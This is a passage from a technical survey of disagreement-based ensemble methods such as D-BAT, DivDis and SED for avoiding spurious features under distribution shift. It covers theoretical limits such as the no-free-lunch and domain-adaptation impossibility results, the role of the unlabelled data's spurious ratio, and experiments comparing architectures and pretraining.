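| **0110** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | – | 2 |
| **0000** | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | – |

No entry exceeds 2, so no two hypotheses agree on more than half of the inputs. Six of the hypotheses have an accuracy of 50% and the seventh is always wrong. Some pairs, such as 1010 and 0101, contradict each other on every input. This is the most disagreement that D-BAT could produce between two predictors, yet each is right on only half of the inputs.

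The same argument works for larger matrices. Two different rows match in half of the columns, and so do one row and the reverse of another, while a row and its own reverse never match. This gives $2N$ strings, no two of which agree in more than half of their positions. If the true labelling is not among them, we can pick any one string and flip, in all the strings, the positions where it differs from the truth. The chosen string then becomes the true labelling, and any two strings still agree as often as before because both change in the same places. Removing the true labelling leaves $2N-1$ hypotheses, each of which agrees with it on at most half of the inputs.

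Benoit and colleagues state no condition on $N$, but their proof needs a Hadamard matrix with $N$ rows. Such a matrix can exist only when $N$ is 1, 2 or a multiple of four, and a simple doubling procedure produces one for every power of two. The proposition is false for $N = 3$. Two hypotheses could then agree on at most one input, and no more than four strings of three digits satisfy this (111, 100, 010 and 001, for instance). That leaves three hypotheses besides the truth, not five. This barely affects the conclusion, since none of the three is right on more than one input.

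A version for more than two classes holds when the number of classes $q$ is prime and the number of test inputs $N$ is a power of $q$. There are then $qN - 1$ hypotheses, any two of which agree on at most $1/q$ of the inputs, and none has an accuracy above $1/q$. With three classes and nine test inputs, there are 26 such hypotheses, each right on at most three inputs.

The proposition shows that a useless diverse set exists, but not that training would find one. A network would have to fit the training labels and produce one of these patterns on the test inputs, and training does not select at random among the sets that do both. Benoit and colleagues report evidence that the predictors found by D-BAT and DivDis reflect the inductive biases of the learning algorithm.

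Even classifiers that use ordinary features can form a useless set. Suppose that animal photographs vary in ten yes-or-no features, including species, background and time of day, and that the test set has one photograph for each of the 1,024 combinations. Species determines the label, but all ten features match it in training. The nine classifiers that each use one of the other features therefore fit the training data perfectly. On the test photographs, each is right exactly half the time, and any two of them agree exactly half the time. The mutual information between any two of the ten classifiers is zero, so DivDis's penalty does not favour pairs that include the species classifier. If DivDis finds that classifier, something other than the penalty must have favoured it.

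### How many predictors a guarantee would need

Training more predictors does not solve the problem if the learner can express every labelling. Benoit and colleagues point out that fitting the training data then leaves all $q^N$ labellings of the $N$ test inputs possible. For 100 inputs and two classes, this is $2^{100}$, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$.

A counting argument gives the minimum size of a set that is certain to contain a good predictor. A predictor has an accuracy of at least 90% on 100 inputs if the true labelling differs from its answers in at most ten places. The number of labellings that close to any given predictor is

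$$\sum_{k=0}^{10} \binom{100}{k} \approx 1.94 \times 10^{13}.$$

Every possible labelling has to be this close to at least one member of the set, so the set needs at least

$$\frac{2^{100}}{1.94 \times 10^{13}} \approx 6.5 \times 10^{16}$$

predictors. The requirement falls quickly for weaker guarantees, as the same calculation shows.

| Accuracy guaranteed on 100 inputs | Predictors needed, at least |
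|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 60% | 36 |
| 70% | about 25,500 |
| 80% | about 1.8 billion |
| 90% | about $6.5 \times 10^{16}$ |

Two predictors are enough for 50%, because one can be the exact opposite of the other. The remaining figures are lower limits on the number of predictors needed, however diverse they are.

By contrast, suppose the learner can use only the ten features in the animal photographs, one at a time, and the training labels show which value of each feature means "cow". Ten predictors, one per feature, are enough to include one with 100% accuracy, whether there are 100 test inputs or a million. The difference comes entirely from the assumption that one of these ten features determines the label. Most experiments with D-BAT and DivDis train only two predictors, and these often include a good one. Benoit and colleagues conclude that the predictors must be both diverse and biased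 towards hypotheses that remain accurate under the shift.

### No-free-lunch theorems

Proposition 2 resembles the no-free-lunch theorems, a much older group of results about learning in general. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) compared learning algorithms by their error on inputs outside the training set. With two classes, every algorithm averages 50% accuracy on such inputs if all labellings are weighted equally.

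*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorem with bowls of oatmeal, which are tasty or not. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds. Suppose the training data contain six of them. The other two have four possible labellings, all consistent with the training data. Whatever an algorithm predicts for these two bowls, it gets both right under one labelling, one right under two labellings, and neither right under the last. Its average accuracy over the four labellings is therefore 50%.

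Showing the algorithm the two remaining bowls without their labels does not change this result, because it rules out none of the four labellings. The theorem therefore applies to disagreement training if the method eventually returns a single predictor and uses no further information to choose it. An oracle that knows the test labels can do better, but mostly when there are few inputs. The better of two opposite predictors averages 75% accuracy on two bowls, but only 54% on 100 inputs with random labels.

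In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020), Wolpert emphasises a formula from which the theorem follows. For accuracy with two classes, it amounts to

$$\text{expected accuracy} = \sum_{f}\sum_{h} P(f \mid d)\, P(h \mid d)\, A(h, f),$$

where $d$ is the training data and $A$ now counts agreement on unseen inputs. $P(h \mid d)$ describes the learning algorithm, since it is the probability that the algorithm returns hypothesis $h$. $P(f \mid d)$ is the probability that the true labelling is $f$, and it does not depend on the algorithm. If all labellings of the unseen inputs are equally likely, every $h$ agrees with $f$ half the time on average, and the sum is 50% for every algorithm. Otherwise the result depends on how well the two distributions match. A disagreement penalty changes only $P(h \mid d)$. It improves the expected accuracy if it moves probability towards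 hypotheses that are likely to be right, and lowers it if it moves probability away from them.

Few people believe that all labellings are equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that assuming so is the same as assuming that learning is impossible, and they reject the conclusion that all algorithms are equally good. In their view, the theorems do show that any algorithm that makes predictions from data alone needs an inductive bias. Many standard methods also take a set of hypotheses that the user chooses, and can be justified relative to that choice. In the ten-feature example, labelled test examples will reliably identify the right classifier if the set contains it, but the theory cannot show that the set contains it.

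The theorem concerns inputs outside the training set. People often object to this in ordinary machine learning, where test data come from the same source as the training data and may repeat inputs already seen. The objection is weaker under distribution shift. In the strict version of the cow example, a cow in the desert is necessarily outside the training set.

### Impossibility results with unlabelled test data

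The assumption of random labels does most of the work in Wolpert's theorem, so it is natural to ask whether more realistic assumptions allow a guarantee. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied a learner that receives labelled examples from one distribution and unlabelled inputs from the distribution on which it will be tested. D-BAT and DivDis work with the same data when their unlabelled inputs come from the test distribution. The paper examines three assumptions that researchers often make about such tasks:

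- **Covariate shift.** The probability of each label for a given input is the same in training and testing, and only the frequency of the inputs changes.
- **Similar inputs.** Any two hypotheses in $\mathcal{H}$ disagree about equally often on training and test inputs. The measure is
$$d = 2 \sup_{h, h' \in \mathcal{H}} \big| P_{D_t}[h \ne h'] - P_{D_{\text{ood}}}[h \ne h'] \big|.$$
- **A hypothesis that works on both.** Some hypothesis in $\mathcal{H}$ has a low error on training and test data together, so that
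$$\lambda = \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \big[ \mathcal{L}_{D_t}(h, h^*) + \mathcal{L}_{D_{\text{ood}}}(h, h^*) \big]$$
is small, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the share of wrong answers.

The second and third assumptions together are enough for ordinary training. Earlier work showed that the test error of any hypothesis in $\mathcal{H}$ exceeds its training error by at most $\lambda + d$. But if disagreement training finds two predictors that differ on a large share of the test inputs, $d$ must be large, and the bound is then too loose to guarantee much.

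Ben-David and colleagues prove that covariate shift cannot replace either of the other two assumptions. Suppose either one is missing and the learner has no labelled test examples. Then for any learning algorithm and any number of examples, there is a labelling for which the algorithm has at least a 50% chance of being wrong on at least half of the test distribution.

The strict version of the cow example shows how a predictor can fail when the training and test inputs are not similar. Suppose every test photograph shows one of the two combinations missing from training. The labels follow the animal in one possible world and the background in another. The training labels and the unlabelled photographs are identical in both worlds, and each world has a classifier that is perfect in training and testing, so $\lambda = 0$. But any answer to a test photograph is right in one world and wrong in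 the other, so a predictor's test error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or more.

For the case without a good joint hypothesis, Ben-David and colleagues place points at equal distances along a line. The odd-numbered points are training inputs with label 0, and the even-numbered points are test inputs. The hypotheses are thresholds that give label 1 to everything left of a cut-off and 0 to everything else. Two thresholds disagree only between their cut-offs, and any such interval contains nearly equal shares of the odd and even points, so $d$ is small. The even points may all have label 0 or all have label 1. Both labellings are compatible with covariate shift because none of the even points appears in training, and the learner again cannot tell which is correct.

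These proofs concern the single predictor that a learner returns. In the cow example, disagreement training could still produce both the animal classifier and the background classifier, and the choice between them would then depend on further information.

Using unlabelled data can also make predictions worse. In another of the paper's examples, the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the example's adjustable parameter is 0.1, training inputs between 0.7 and 0.9 have label 0 and the rest have label 1, while all test inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. The threshold with the lowest training error has its cut-off at 0.7 and gives every test input the label 0. A popular alternative gives more weight to training examples that resemble the unlabelled test inputs. These training examples have label 1, so the reweighted method gives every test input the label 1. Reweighting therefore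 reduces the error from 100% to 0% if the test labels are 1, but raises it from 0% to 100% if they are 0. Ben-David and colleagues make both cases compatible with covariate shift by letting training and test inputs alternate between 0.9 and 1, as in the previous example.

*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, a later paper by Ben-David and Urner, shows that even under very strong assumptions about how the two distributions are related, the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. But in some settings most of these examples can be unlabelled test inputs, and no more labelled examples are needed than in ordinary learning. Unlabelled data can therefore provably help, provided the assumptions connecting them to the labels are true.

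### What structured labels leave open

All of these results allow labellings that seem unlikely to occur in practice. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) use this point to reply to the no-free-lunch theorems in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a string. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. For example, among all strings of 100 binary labels, fewer than two in a million have a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string.

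Goldblum and colleagues use this to prove a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. Let $n$ examples have random labels from $C$ classes, and let $\text{CE}(p)$ be the average cross-entropy loss of a classifier $p$, which is $\ln C$ for uniform guessing. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every classifier satisfies

$$\text{CE}(p) \ge \ln C - \frac{\ln 2}{n}\Big(K(p) + 2\log_2 K(p) + \log\tfrac{1}{\delta} + c\Big),$$

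where $K(p)$ is the length of the shortest program for the classifier and $c$ is a small constant. A classifier can therefore do much better than guessing on random labels only if its own description grows in proportion to the number of labels. In effect, it has to store them.

Real labels can often be compressed, which would be extremely unlikely if they were random. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and on several tables of data, then used the compressed networks to encode the labels. For the image datasets and most of the tables, the encodings were far shorter than a plain list of labels, even counting the networks themselves. They also rearranged tables about subjects such as airline delays into images, and found that networks designed for photographs still generalised to unseen rows. They attribute this to real data and neural networks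 both tending towards low complexity, which lets one kind of learner work on many problems.

This is good evidence against treating all labellings as equally likely. It also weakens the practical force of the counting argument, since nobody needs a set of predictors that covers every labelling of 100 photographs. But Wolpert had already pointed out that earlier replies based on program length assume a particular distribution over problems, which is consistent with his theorem. He adds that showing the real distribution to be non-uniform does not by itself show which algorithm suits it. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) similarly concludes that no argument justifies a simple set of hypotheses for every possible problem, although one can justify learning within a set once it has been assumed. Goldblum and colleagues' case for simplicity does not conflict with this because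 it is empirical, but its strength depends on how closely the data they tested match the data on which a predictor will be used.

Distribution shift puts that match in doubt. One of the guarantees that Goldblum and colleagues discuss says that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{K_p(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\hat R(h)$ is the error on $n$ training examples, $R(h)$ is the expected error on new examples from the same distribution, and $K_p(h)$ is a version of the program length. A hypothesis with a 1,000-bit program and no errors on 50,000 training examples has an expected error of at most about 8.3%, at a confidence level of 95%. The bound does not mention the test distribution $D_{\text{ood}}$, and Goldblum and colleagues themselves distinguish the problems in no-free-lunch theorems from failures on out-of-distribution inputs.

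In the images that pair digits with vehicles, the digit classifier and the vehicle classifier can both fit the training labels, and both are highly structured compared with a random labelling. The bound applies to both. The digit classifier probably has the shorter program, which would give it the tighter bound, but that classifier fails when the vehicle determines the test label.

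## How the unlabelled data and the loss decide which predictor is found

Disagreement training can separate a digit classifier from a vehicle classifier only if the unlabelled images include some that pair digits and vehicles differently from the training images. Benoit and colleagues show that the proportion of such images also matters, and that D-BAT and DivDis need different proportions. They prove this for a two-feature problem and then test it on images.

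### A problem with an exact solution

The inputs are points $(x_1, x_2)$ with both coordinates between $-1$ and $1$. The true rule $h^*$ gives label 1 when $x_1 > 0$, and the spurious rule $h_{\text{sp}}$ gives label 1 when $x_2 < 0$. The two rules agree when the coordinates have opposite signs, as they do for all training points, and disagree when the coordinates have the same sign. The spurious ratio $r$ is therefore the share of unlabelled points whose coordinates have opposite signs.

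The learner can only use straight boundaries through the centre of the square. A boundary at an angle $\beta$ to the horizontal axis gives the classifier

$$h_\beta(x) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ x_1 \sin\beta > x_2 \cos\beta, \ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

An angle of 0 degrees gives the spurious rule, 90 degrees gives the true rule, and 180 degrees gives the reverse of the spurious rule. Every angle from 0 to 90 degrees fits all the training labels, because the boundary passes only through regions without training points. Benoit and colleagues assume that ordinary training returns the spurious rule as the first predictor, and they work out the angle of the second. To compare the penalties alone, they use a version of DivDis, called DivDis-Seq, that trains its predictors one after another, as D-BAT does.

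At $r = 0$, both coordinates of every unlabelled point have the same sign. To contradict the spurious rule on all of these points, D-BAT's second predictor must give label 1 when both coordinates are positive and 0 when both are negative. Any boundary from 90 to 180 degrees does this, but only the one at 90 degrees also fits the training labels, so D-BAT finds the true rule.

At $r = 0.5$, the unlabelled points cover the whole square evenly, and only the reversed rule, with its boundary at 180 degrees, contradicts the spurious rule everywhere. The reversed rule is wrong on every training point, but D-BAT still selects it in the proof, which assumes completely confident classifiers. Under that assumption, agreement on a single unlabelled point gives a penalty of $-\log 0$, which is infinite. The proof works only if the training loss stays finite, as the error rate does, because the cross-entropy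 of the reversed rule would also be infinite. When the classifiers are less than completely confident, the result depends on the penalty weight $\alpha$, and Benoit and colleagues obtained the reversed rule in experiments with a large $\alpha$.

DivDis-Seq minimises mutual information, which is zero here when the two predictors agree on exactly half of the unlabelled points. The points with $x_2 > 0$ are enough for the calculation, because the others mirror them. In Benoit and colleagues' construction, these points fill a rectangle in which $x_1$ runs from $-r/(1-r)$ to $1$ and $x_2$ from $0$ to $1$. Its area is $1/(1-r)$. The spurious rule gives the whole rectangle label 0, while the second predictor gives label 1 to the part where $x_1 > x_2 \cot\beta$. For angles between 45 and 90 degrees, that part has an area of $1 - \tfrac12\cot\beta$. The predictors therefore disagree on half of the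 points when

$$(1-r)\left(1 - \tfrac12 \cot\beta\right) = \tfrac12, \quad\text{which gives}\quad \cot\beta = \frac{1-2r}{1-r}.$$

Solving for the angle gives Benoit and colleagues' formula,

$$\beta(r) = \frac{\pi}{2} - \arctan\left(\frac{1-2r}{1-r}\right).$$

The table also lists the accuracy each second predictor would have on test points spread evenly over the square, where the spurious rule is right half the time.

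| Spurious ratio of the unlabelled data | DivDis-Seq angle | DivDis-Seq accuracy | D-BAT angle | D-BAT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45° | 75% | 90° | 100% |
| 0.25 | about 56° | 83% | 180° | 50% |
| 0.5 | 90° | 100% | 180° | 50% |

D-BAT's angle jumps to 180 degrees as soon as $r$ exceeds 0, because some unlabelled points then lie in the training regions and the proof requires the predictors to disagree on all of them. With a finite sample, the boundary instead turns gradually from 90 towards 180 degrees, as Benoit and colleagues saw when they trained linear classifiers on 500 labelled and 5,000 unlabelled points. A small three-layer neural network behaved similarly. At ratios of 0.25 and 0.5, D-BAT's second network misclassified training points, while DivDis-Seq's still fit them. The original DivDis, which trains both predictors at once, found the true rule at 0.5 but not at 0.

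The result, which Benoit and colleagues call Proposition 1, holds because each penalty favours a particular amount of agreement with the spurious rule on the unlabelled data. D-BAT favours no agreement, and DivDis favours agreement on half the data when the labels are equally common. The true rule agrees with the spurious rule on a share $r$ of the data, so D-BAT favours the true rule only if $r = 0$, and DivDis only if $r = 1/2$. Choosing a penalty therefore amounts to guessing how often the spurious feature will be right on the unlabelled data.

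### The same test with images

For the tasks with a digit above a vehicle or a piece of clothing, Benoit and colleagues then varied how often the unlabelled images kept the pairings from training. The test images paired the two halves at random, and all the networks were LeNets.

D-BAT was most accurate at a ratio of 0, and both versions of DivDis were most accurate at 0.5. A method could lose up to 30 percentage points away from its best ratio. All the methods unavoidably fell towards 50% as the ratio approached 1, because at 1 the unlabelled images pair digits and vehicles exactly as the training images do.

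Tuning the penalty weight did not close the gap. Benoit and colleagues started with large weights, 5 for D-BAT and 50 for DivDis, so that the penalties would take full effect. They then tried other values and selected the best one for each ratio using labelled images in which digit and vehicle were unrelated. Larger weights generally worked better, but each method's best ratio stayed the same. A user without such labelled images would be even less able to compensate by tuning the weight. Training more than two predictors did not close the gap either.

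The effect was much smaller on CelebA-CC, where the label is hair colour and the spurious feature is gender. The table gives average test accuracy.

| Spurious ratio of the unlabelled data | D-BAT | DivDis-Seq |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 1 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method did best at the ratio that Proposition 1 predicts, but moving from one method's best ratio to the other's changed accuracy by only 1.8 points for D-BAT and 1.3 for DivDis-Seq. DivDis-Seq matched D-BAT at a ratio of 0, although in theory this is the worst case for DivDis, since the true rule is then the exact reverse of the spurious one. The large losses, of 8 to 13 points, came between ratios of 0.5 and 1. On these photographs, whether the unlabelled data broke the correlation mattered much more than how far they broke it. Average accuracy may hide larger changes in the rarer combinations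 of gender and hair colour, which worst-group accuracy would reveal.

### Choosing the data is an assumption about the shift

Benoit and colleagues suggest two remedies: collecting unlabelled data with a particular spurious ratio, or mixing the two penalties according to an estimate of the ratio. Both require knowledge that a developer may not have. To assemble photographs with a ratio of 0, for example, someone would have to pick out the cows on sand and the camels on grass. They would need to know that the background is the suspect feature and which animal each photograph shows, so they could just as well label the photographs.

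A ratio of 0.5 is less demanding, because the developer only needs a collection in which background and animal are unrelated. The developer must still assume which feature will lose its predictive power. If the developer varies the time of day but leaves every cow on grass, the predictors can disagree about daylight while all still relying on the background.

Unlabelled photographs from the place where the predictor will be used avoid this choice, but their ratio could be anything. If 70% of the animals there stand on their usual ground, the animal classifier agrees with the background classifier on 70% of the photographs, and some other predictor has lower values of both penalties. A weak penalty may do little harm here, since the training loss can hold the second predictor to the usual answers on the 70% and leave it free to disagree on the rest. In the experiments with digits and vehicles,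 however, adjusting the penalty's weight did not make up for an unsuitable ratio.

The composition of the unlabelled data can also affect other methods that learn from it, though not always in the same direction. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies a strong model trained on the labels that a weaker model gives to unlabelled data. The strong model gains less when the share of minority examples, such as cows on sand, differs greatly between the labelled and unlabelled data. Disagreement training needs a difference of this kind, because without it the unlabelled data cannot separate the two features.

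A bad choice of unlabelled data can also introduce another shortcut, the limitation Pagliardini and colleagues name for D-BAT. For example, if the unlabelled photographs had a date printed in one corner and the labelled ones did not, the second predictor could reverse the background rule on dated photographs and never use the animal. This can happen at any spurious ratio, even the one that best suits the penalty.

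### Disagreement on hard training examples

Suitable unlabelled data are especially difficult to define for a large, varied dataset such as ImageNet, where nobody has a full list of the spurious features. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, therefore apply D-BAT's penalty to the training images themselves. Their method, SED, multiplies the penalty on training example $n$ by the weight

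$$w_n = \frac{\ell_n}{\bar\ell^{\,2}},$$

where $\ell_n$ is the loss of the models' averaged prediction on that example and $\bar\ell$ is the mean of these losses over the current batch. If the mean loss is 0.5, an example with a loss of 2 gets a weight of 8, and an example with a loss of 0.1 gets 0.4. The models thus feel the most pressure to disagree on the examples that they find hard. The average weight in a batch is $1/\bar\ell$, so the penalty is weak early in training, when the losses are high and a large loss is not yet a sign of an unusual image.

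SED also compares only one random pair of models in each batch. With five models, this cuts the time for one pass through the data from 585 to 53 seconds. The models share a pretrained vision transformer whose weights stay fixed, and SED trains only the last two layers of each.

Rubinstein and colleagues tested sets of five models on ImageNet-A, which contains photographs chosen to fool an earlier network, and ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, cartoons and other renditions. D-BAT and DivDis used unlabelled images from ImageNet-R. The "best model" columns give accuracy under ideal selection, and the other two columns give the accuracy of the five models' averaged outputs.

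| Method | Best model, ImageNet-A | Best model, ImageNet-R | Averaged, ImageNet-A | Averaged, ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent models | 37.9% | 44.9% | 39.9% | 46.3% |
| Independent, varied training settings | 38.5% | 45.4% | 39.9% | 46.5% |
| DivDis | 35.8% | 40.8% | 36.3% | 41.8% |
| D-BAT | 36.6% | 44.3% | 37.8% | 45.2% |
| SED | 38.3% | 45.3% | 43.0% | 48.7% |

SED improved the averaged predictions, but its best model was no better than the best of five independent models with varied settings, so there is little evidence that disagreement on hard examples finds a predictor that ordinary training does not. With 50 models, the averaged predictions reached 50.6% accuracy on ImageNet-A and 53.8% on ImageNet-R, compared with 42.5% and 48.5% for independent models with varied settings. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 85.5% to 83.6%.

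The random pairing improved accuracy as well as saving time. When Rubinstein and colleagues included all five models in every batch, the averaged accuracy on ImageNet-R was 44.9%, which was lower than that of independent models. Pairs reached 48.1% in the same series of runs. Rubinstein and colleagues also observed that random pairing sometimes makes models diverse without any disagreement penalty. The gain in the table may therefore come as much from the pairing as from the choice of hard examples. The gain also depended on the pretrained network. With a ResNet-18 in place of the transformer, SED and independent models both scored 20.8% on ImageNet-R.

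The experiments also tested whether the choice of unlabelled data still matters at this scale. D-BAT's averaged accuracies were identical to one decimal place whether its models were trained to disagree on ImageNet-A or on ImageNet-R, probably because the models disagreed so little. On slightly corrupted photographs, five D-BAT models gave an average of 1.04 different answers per image. The choice did affect DivDis, which scored 45.2% on ImageNet-R when trained to disagree on ImageNet-A, but only 41.8% when trained to disagree on images from ImageNet-R itself. The SED models that were best at detecting corrupted images gave five different answers to practically every photograph, corrupted or not, and their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 1.0%.

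On the original Waterbirds, with four models per set, the best SED model reached a worst-group accuracy of 83.5%, compared with 76.5% for ordinary training, 78.3% for D-BAT and 87.2% for DivDis. Waterbirds suits SED because the 240 mismatched training images are hard for a network that relies on the background. If the spurious feature fits every training label, as in Waterbirds-CC, no hard example can distinguish it from the true feature. SED therefore in effect assumes that the training set contains some examples that the spurious feature doesn't fit. Rubinstein and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown when their method should help.

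### Generated images

Another option is to generate the missing combinations. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) train a diffusion model on the same fully correlated images as the classifiers. A diffusion model is a network that produces images by gradually removing noise. If training stops at the right time, the model generates combinations that are missing from its training images. For example, a model trained on faces that include no female children can produce a picture of a female child.

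The timing matters because the generated images change during training. At first, many show new combinations but do not yet resemble the data. After long training, they accurately reproduce the training distribution, including the spurious correlation. The useful images come from a period in between. For a dataset of coloured shapes, Scimeca and colleagues located this period using a classifier trained on all combinations, which a developer with only correlated data would not have.

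The experiments compared five disagreement penalties on sets of 100 ResNet-18 networks, using 3,000 generated images to compute the penalty. For each dataset, the table shows the penalty that moved the most networks away from the easiest feature. Accuracies are averaged over the networks and measured on held-out images with the original correlation.

| Dataset and easiest feature | Accuracy without penalty | Real images: networks that left the feature | Real images: accuracy | Generated images: networks that left the feature | Generated images: accuracy |
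|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes (colour) | 100% | 16% | 72.9% | 11% | 78.6% |
| UTKFace (ethnicity) | 92.0% | 38% | 84.7% | 23% | 81.6% |
| CelebA (pale skin) | 85.7% | 14% | 72.4% | 9% | 65.0% |

Without a penalty, all 100 networks relied on the easiest feature, so the generated images had an effect. Scimeca and colleagues describe this effect as comparable to that of real images with uncorrelated features, and their measures of how much the networks' outputs differ support this. But the shares in the table are consistently lower for generated images. The choice of penalty also mattered. With generated images, DivDis's penalty moved 6% of the networks away from the easiest feature on the coloured shapes, 2% on UTKFace and none on CelebA.

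The shares also overstate how many useful predictors the method found. Scimeca and colleagues count a network as relying on whichever feature gives it the highest accuracy in separate tests, even if that accuracy is low. Across the datasets and penalties, the sets' accuracy on the neglected features rose by 0.5 to 8.2 points. Many networks also lost accuracy on the original task, which conflicts with the aim of finding predictors that fit the training data equally well.

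A more recent method alters the training images instead of using extra data or a generator. Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, work with satellite images and spiking networks, whose units communicate in discrete pulses to save energy. They attach five small classifiers to a fixed network and train them to label clear images correctly while disagreeing on blurred ones. They chose blurring because, of the several alterations they tested, it made the answers of five independently trained networks the most uncertain.

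The aim is to detect unfamiliar images. On two test collections, three networks with five classifiers each did at least as well at this as five complete networks, with about 38% fewer parameters. Blurring is less likely to help find a causal predictor, because it keeps the main colours and layout of a scene. A blurred photograph of a cow on grass still has a brown shape on a green field, so it cannot show whether a classifier relies on the cow or the grass.

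## Experiments that change the learner and keep the method

The choice of pretrained network made a large difference to SED, which improved on independent models with a transformer but not with a ResNet-18. Benoit and colleagues tested how much D-BAT and DivDis depend on the same choice by keeping the methods and datasets fixed and changing the network's architecture and starting weights.

### Ten learners on two datasets

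The experiment used ResNet50, a convolutional network that applies the same small filters across the whole image, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that cuts the image into patches and learns how to combine information from them. Each network started either from random weights ("from scratch") or from weights pretrained on ImageNet-1k, the version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes. Supervised pretraining uses the ImageNet labels, while self-supervised pretraining uses only the images. Self-supervised methods include MoCo-v2, which trains a network to match two altered copies of the same photograph, and MAE, which trains it to fill in hidden patches.

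The table shows seven of the ten combinations. It gives worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds-CC and average accuracy on real-world photographs for Office-Home. All figures are averages over three runs. The D-BAT columns show the second predictor, because the first comes from ordinary training. The DivDis columns show the better of two heads.

| Network and starting weights | Waterbirds-CC: ordinary | D-BAT | DivDis | Office-Home: ordinary | D-BAT | DivDis |
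|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, from scratch | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 10.4% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| ViT-B/16, from scratch | 13.5% | 8.6% | 7.8% | 5.1% | 8.1% | 9.4% |
| ResNet50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% | 25.2% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| ViT-B/16, MAE | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% | 61.2% | 61.9% | 47.9% |
| ViT-B/16, DINO (self-supervised) | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% | 55.5% | 61.6% | 10.3% |
| ResNet50, supervised | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 55.9% |
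| ViT-B/16, supervised | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% | 75.9% | 79.2% | 70.7% |

The other three were ResNet50s with different pretraining, and none of them came first or second in any column.

On Waterbirds-CC, random guessing would give a worst-group accuracy of about 50%, and a classifier that uses only the background would score 0%. Only four of the 20 results for disagreement training across all ten learners are above 50%, and three of those four come from networks with supervised pretraining. So in most cases, even the better predictor did worse than random guessing on at least one combination of bird and background.

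The ResNet50 rows show that pretraining and disagreement achieve much more together than separately. Compared with ordinary training from random weights, supervised pretraining alone adds 21.5 points and D-BAT alone adds 6.4. Using both adds 59.1 points, about twice the sum of the separate gains. DivDis adds 16.4 points alone and 61.9 with pretraining. A good network was not enough by itself, since ordinary training never exceeded 35.6% with any of the ten learners.

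The original papers on both methods also used the supervised ResNet50. DivDis scored lower here than the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported, but Benoit and colleagues had turned off its data augmentation (random alterations to the training images) and used a different build of the dataset.

On Office-Home, changing the network improved accuracy far more than changing the method. Replacing the supervised ResNet50 with the supervised ViT-B/16 raised ordinary training's accuracy from 58.3% to 75.9%, and D-BAT then added 3.3 points. Averaged over all ten learners, D-BAT's second predictor was about 2 points better than ordinary training on Office-Home, compared with about 20 points on Waterbirds-CC. DivDis did worse than ordinary training with seven of the ten learners. These results fit the idea that disagreement helps most when a single shortcut explains the errors, as in Waterbirds-CC.

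### Choosing a network in advance

Benoit and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet was a poor guide for choosing the network. The ViT with MAE pretraining was the most accurate on ImageNet after fine-tuning, but it trailed the best network by 12 to 32 points when combined with D-BAT or DivDis. The ViT with DINO pretraining was third on ImageNet, but DivDis reached only 10.3% with it on Office-Home. Ordinary training from the same starting weights reached 55.5%, so the weights were usable and the problem was how DivDis trained them.

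The results of ordinary training are not a much better guide. On Waterbirds-CC, MoCo-v2 had the highest accuracy with ordinary training, but D-BAT improved it by only half a point. The MAE network reached only 11.9% with ordinary training, and D-BAT improved it by 43.6 points. A network that did well with one method could also do poorly with the other. The supervised ViT came second with D-BAT on Waterbirds-CC but scored lower with DivDis than with ordinary training.

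The self-supervised networks may have scored badly partly because the training settings did not suit them. Benoit and colleagues tuned the penalty weight for each network, but they used the same optimiser and a learning rate of 0.001 throughout. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also trained networks the ordinary way and tested them on Office-Home's real-world photographs. Their ResNet50 reached 68.6% with MoCo-v2 weights and 75.7% with supervised weights, a difference of 7 points, compared with 33 points in Benoit and colleagues' experiment. Yu and colleagues trained on three styles of image instead of two, but a third style seems unlikely to help one set of starting weights so much more than the other.

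### The best architecture depends on the unlabelled data

A second experiment removed pretraining and compared two architectures on CIFAR-10: a ResNet18 and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network with no built-in tendency to treat neighbouring pixels together. The true labels divided the ten classes into two groups of five. Benoit and colleagues constructed two spurious labelling rules, one that the MLP tends to learn and one that the ResNet18 tends to learn. They kept only the roughly 12,000 training images on which both rules gave the true label.

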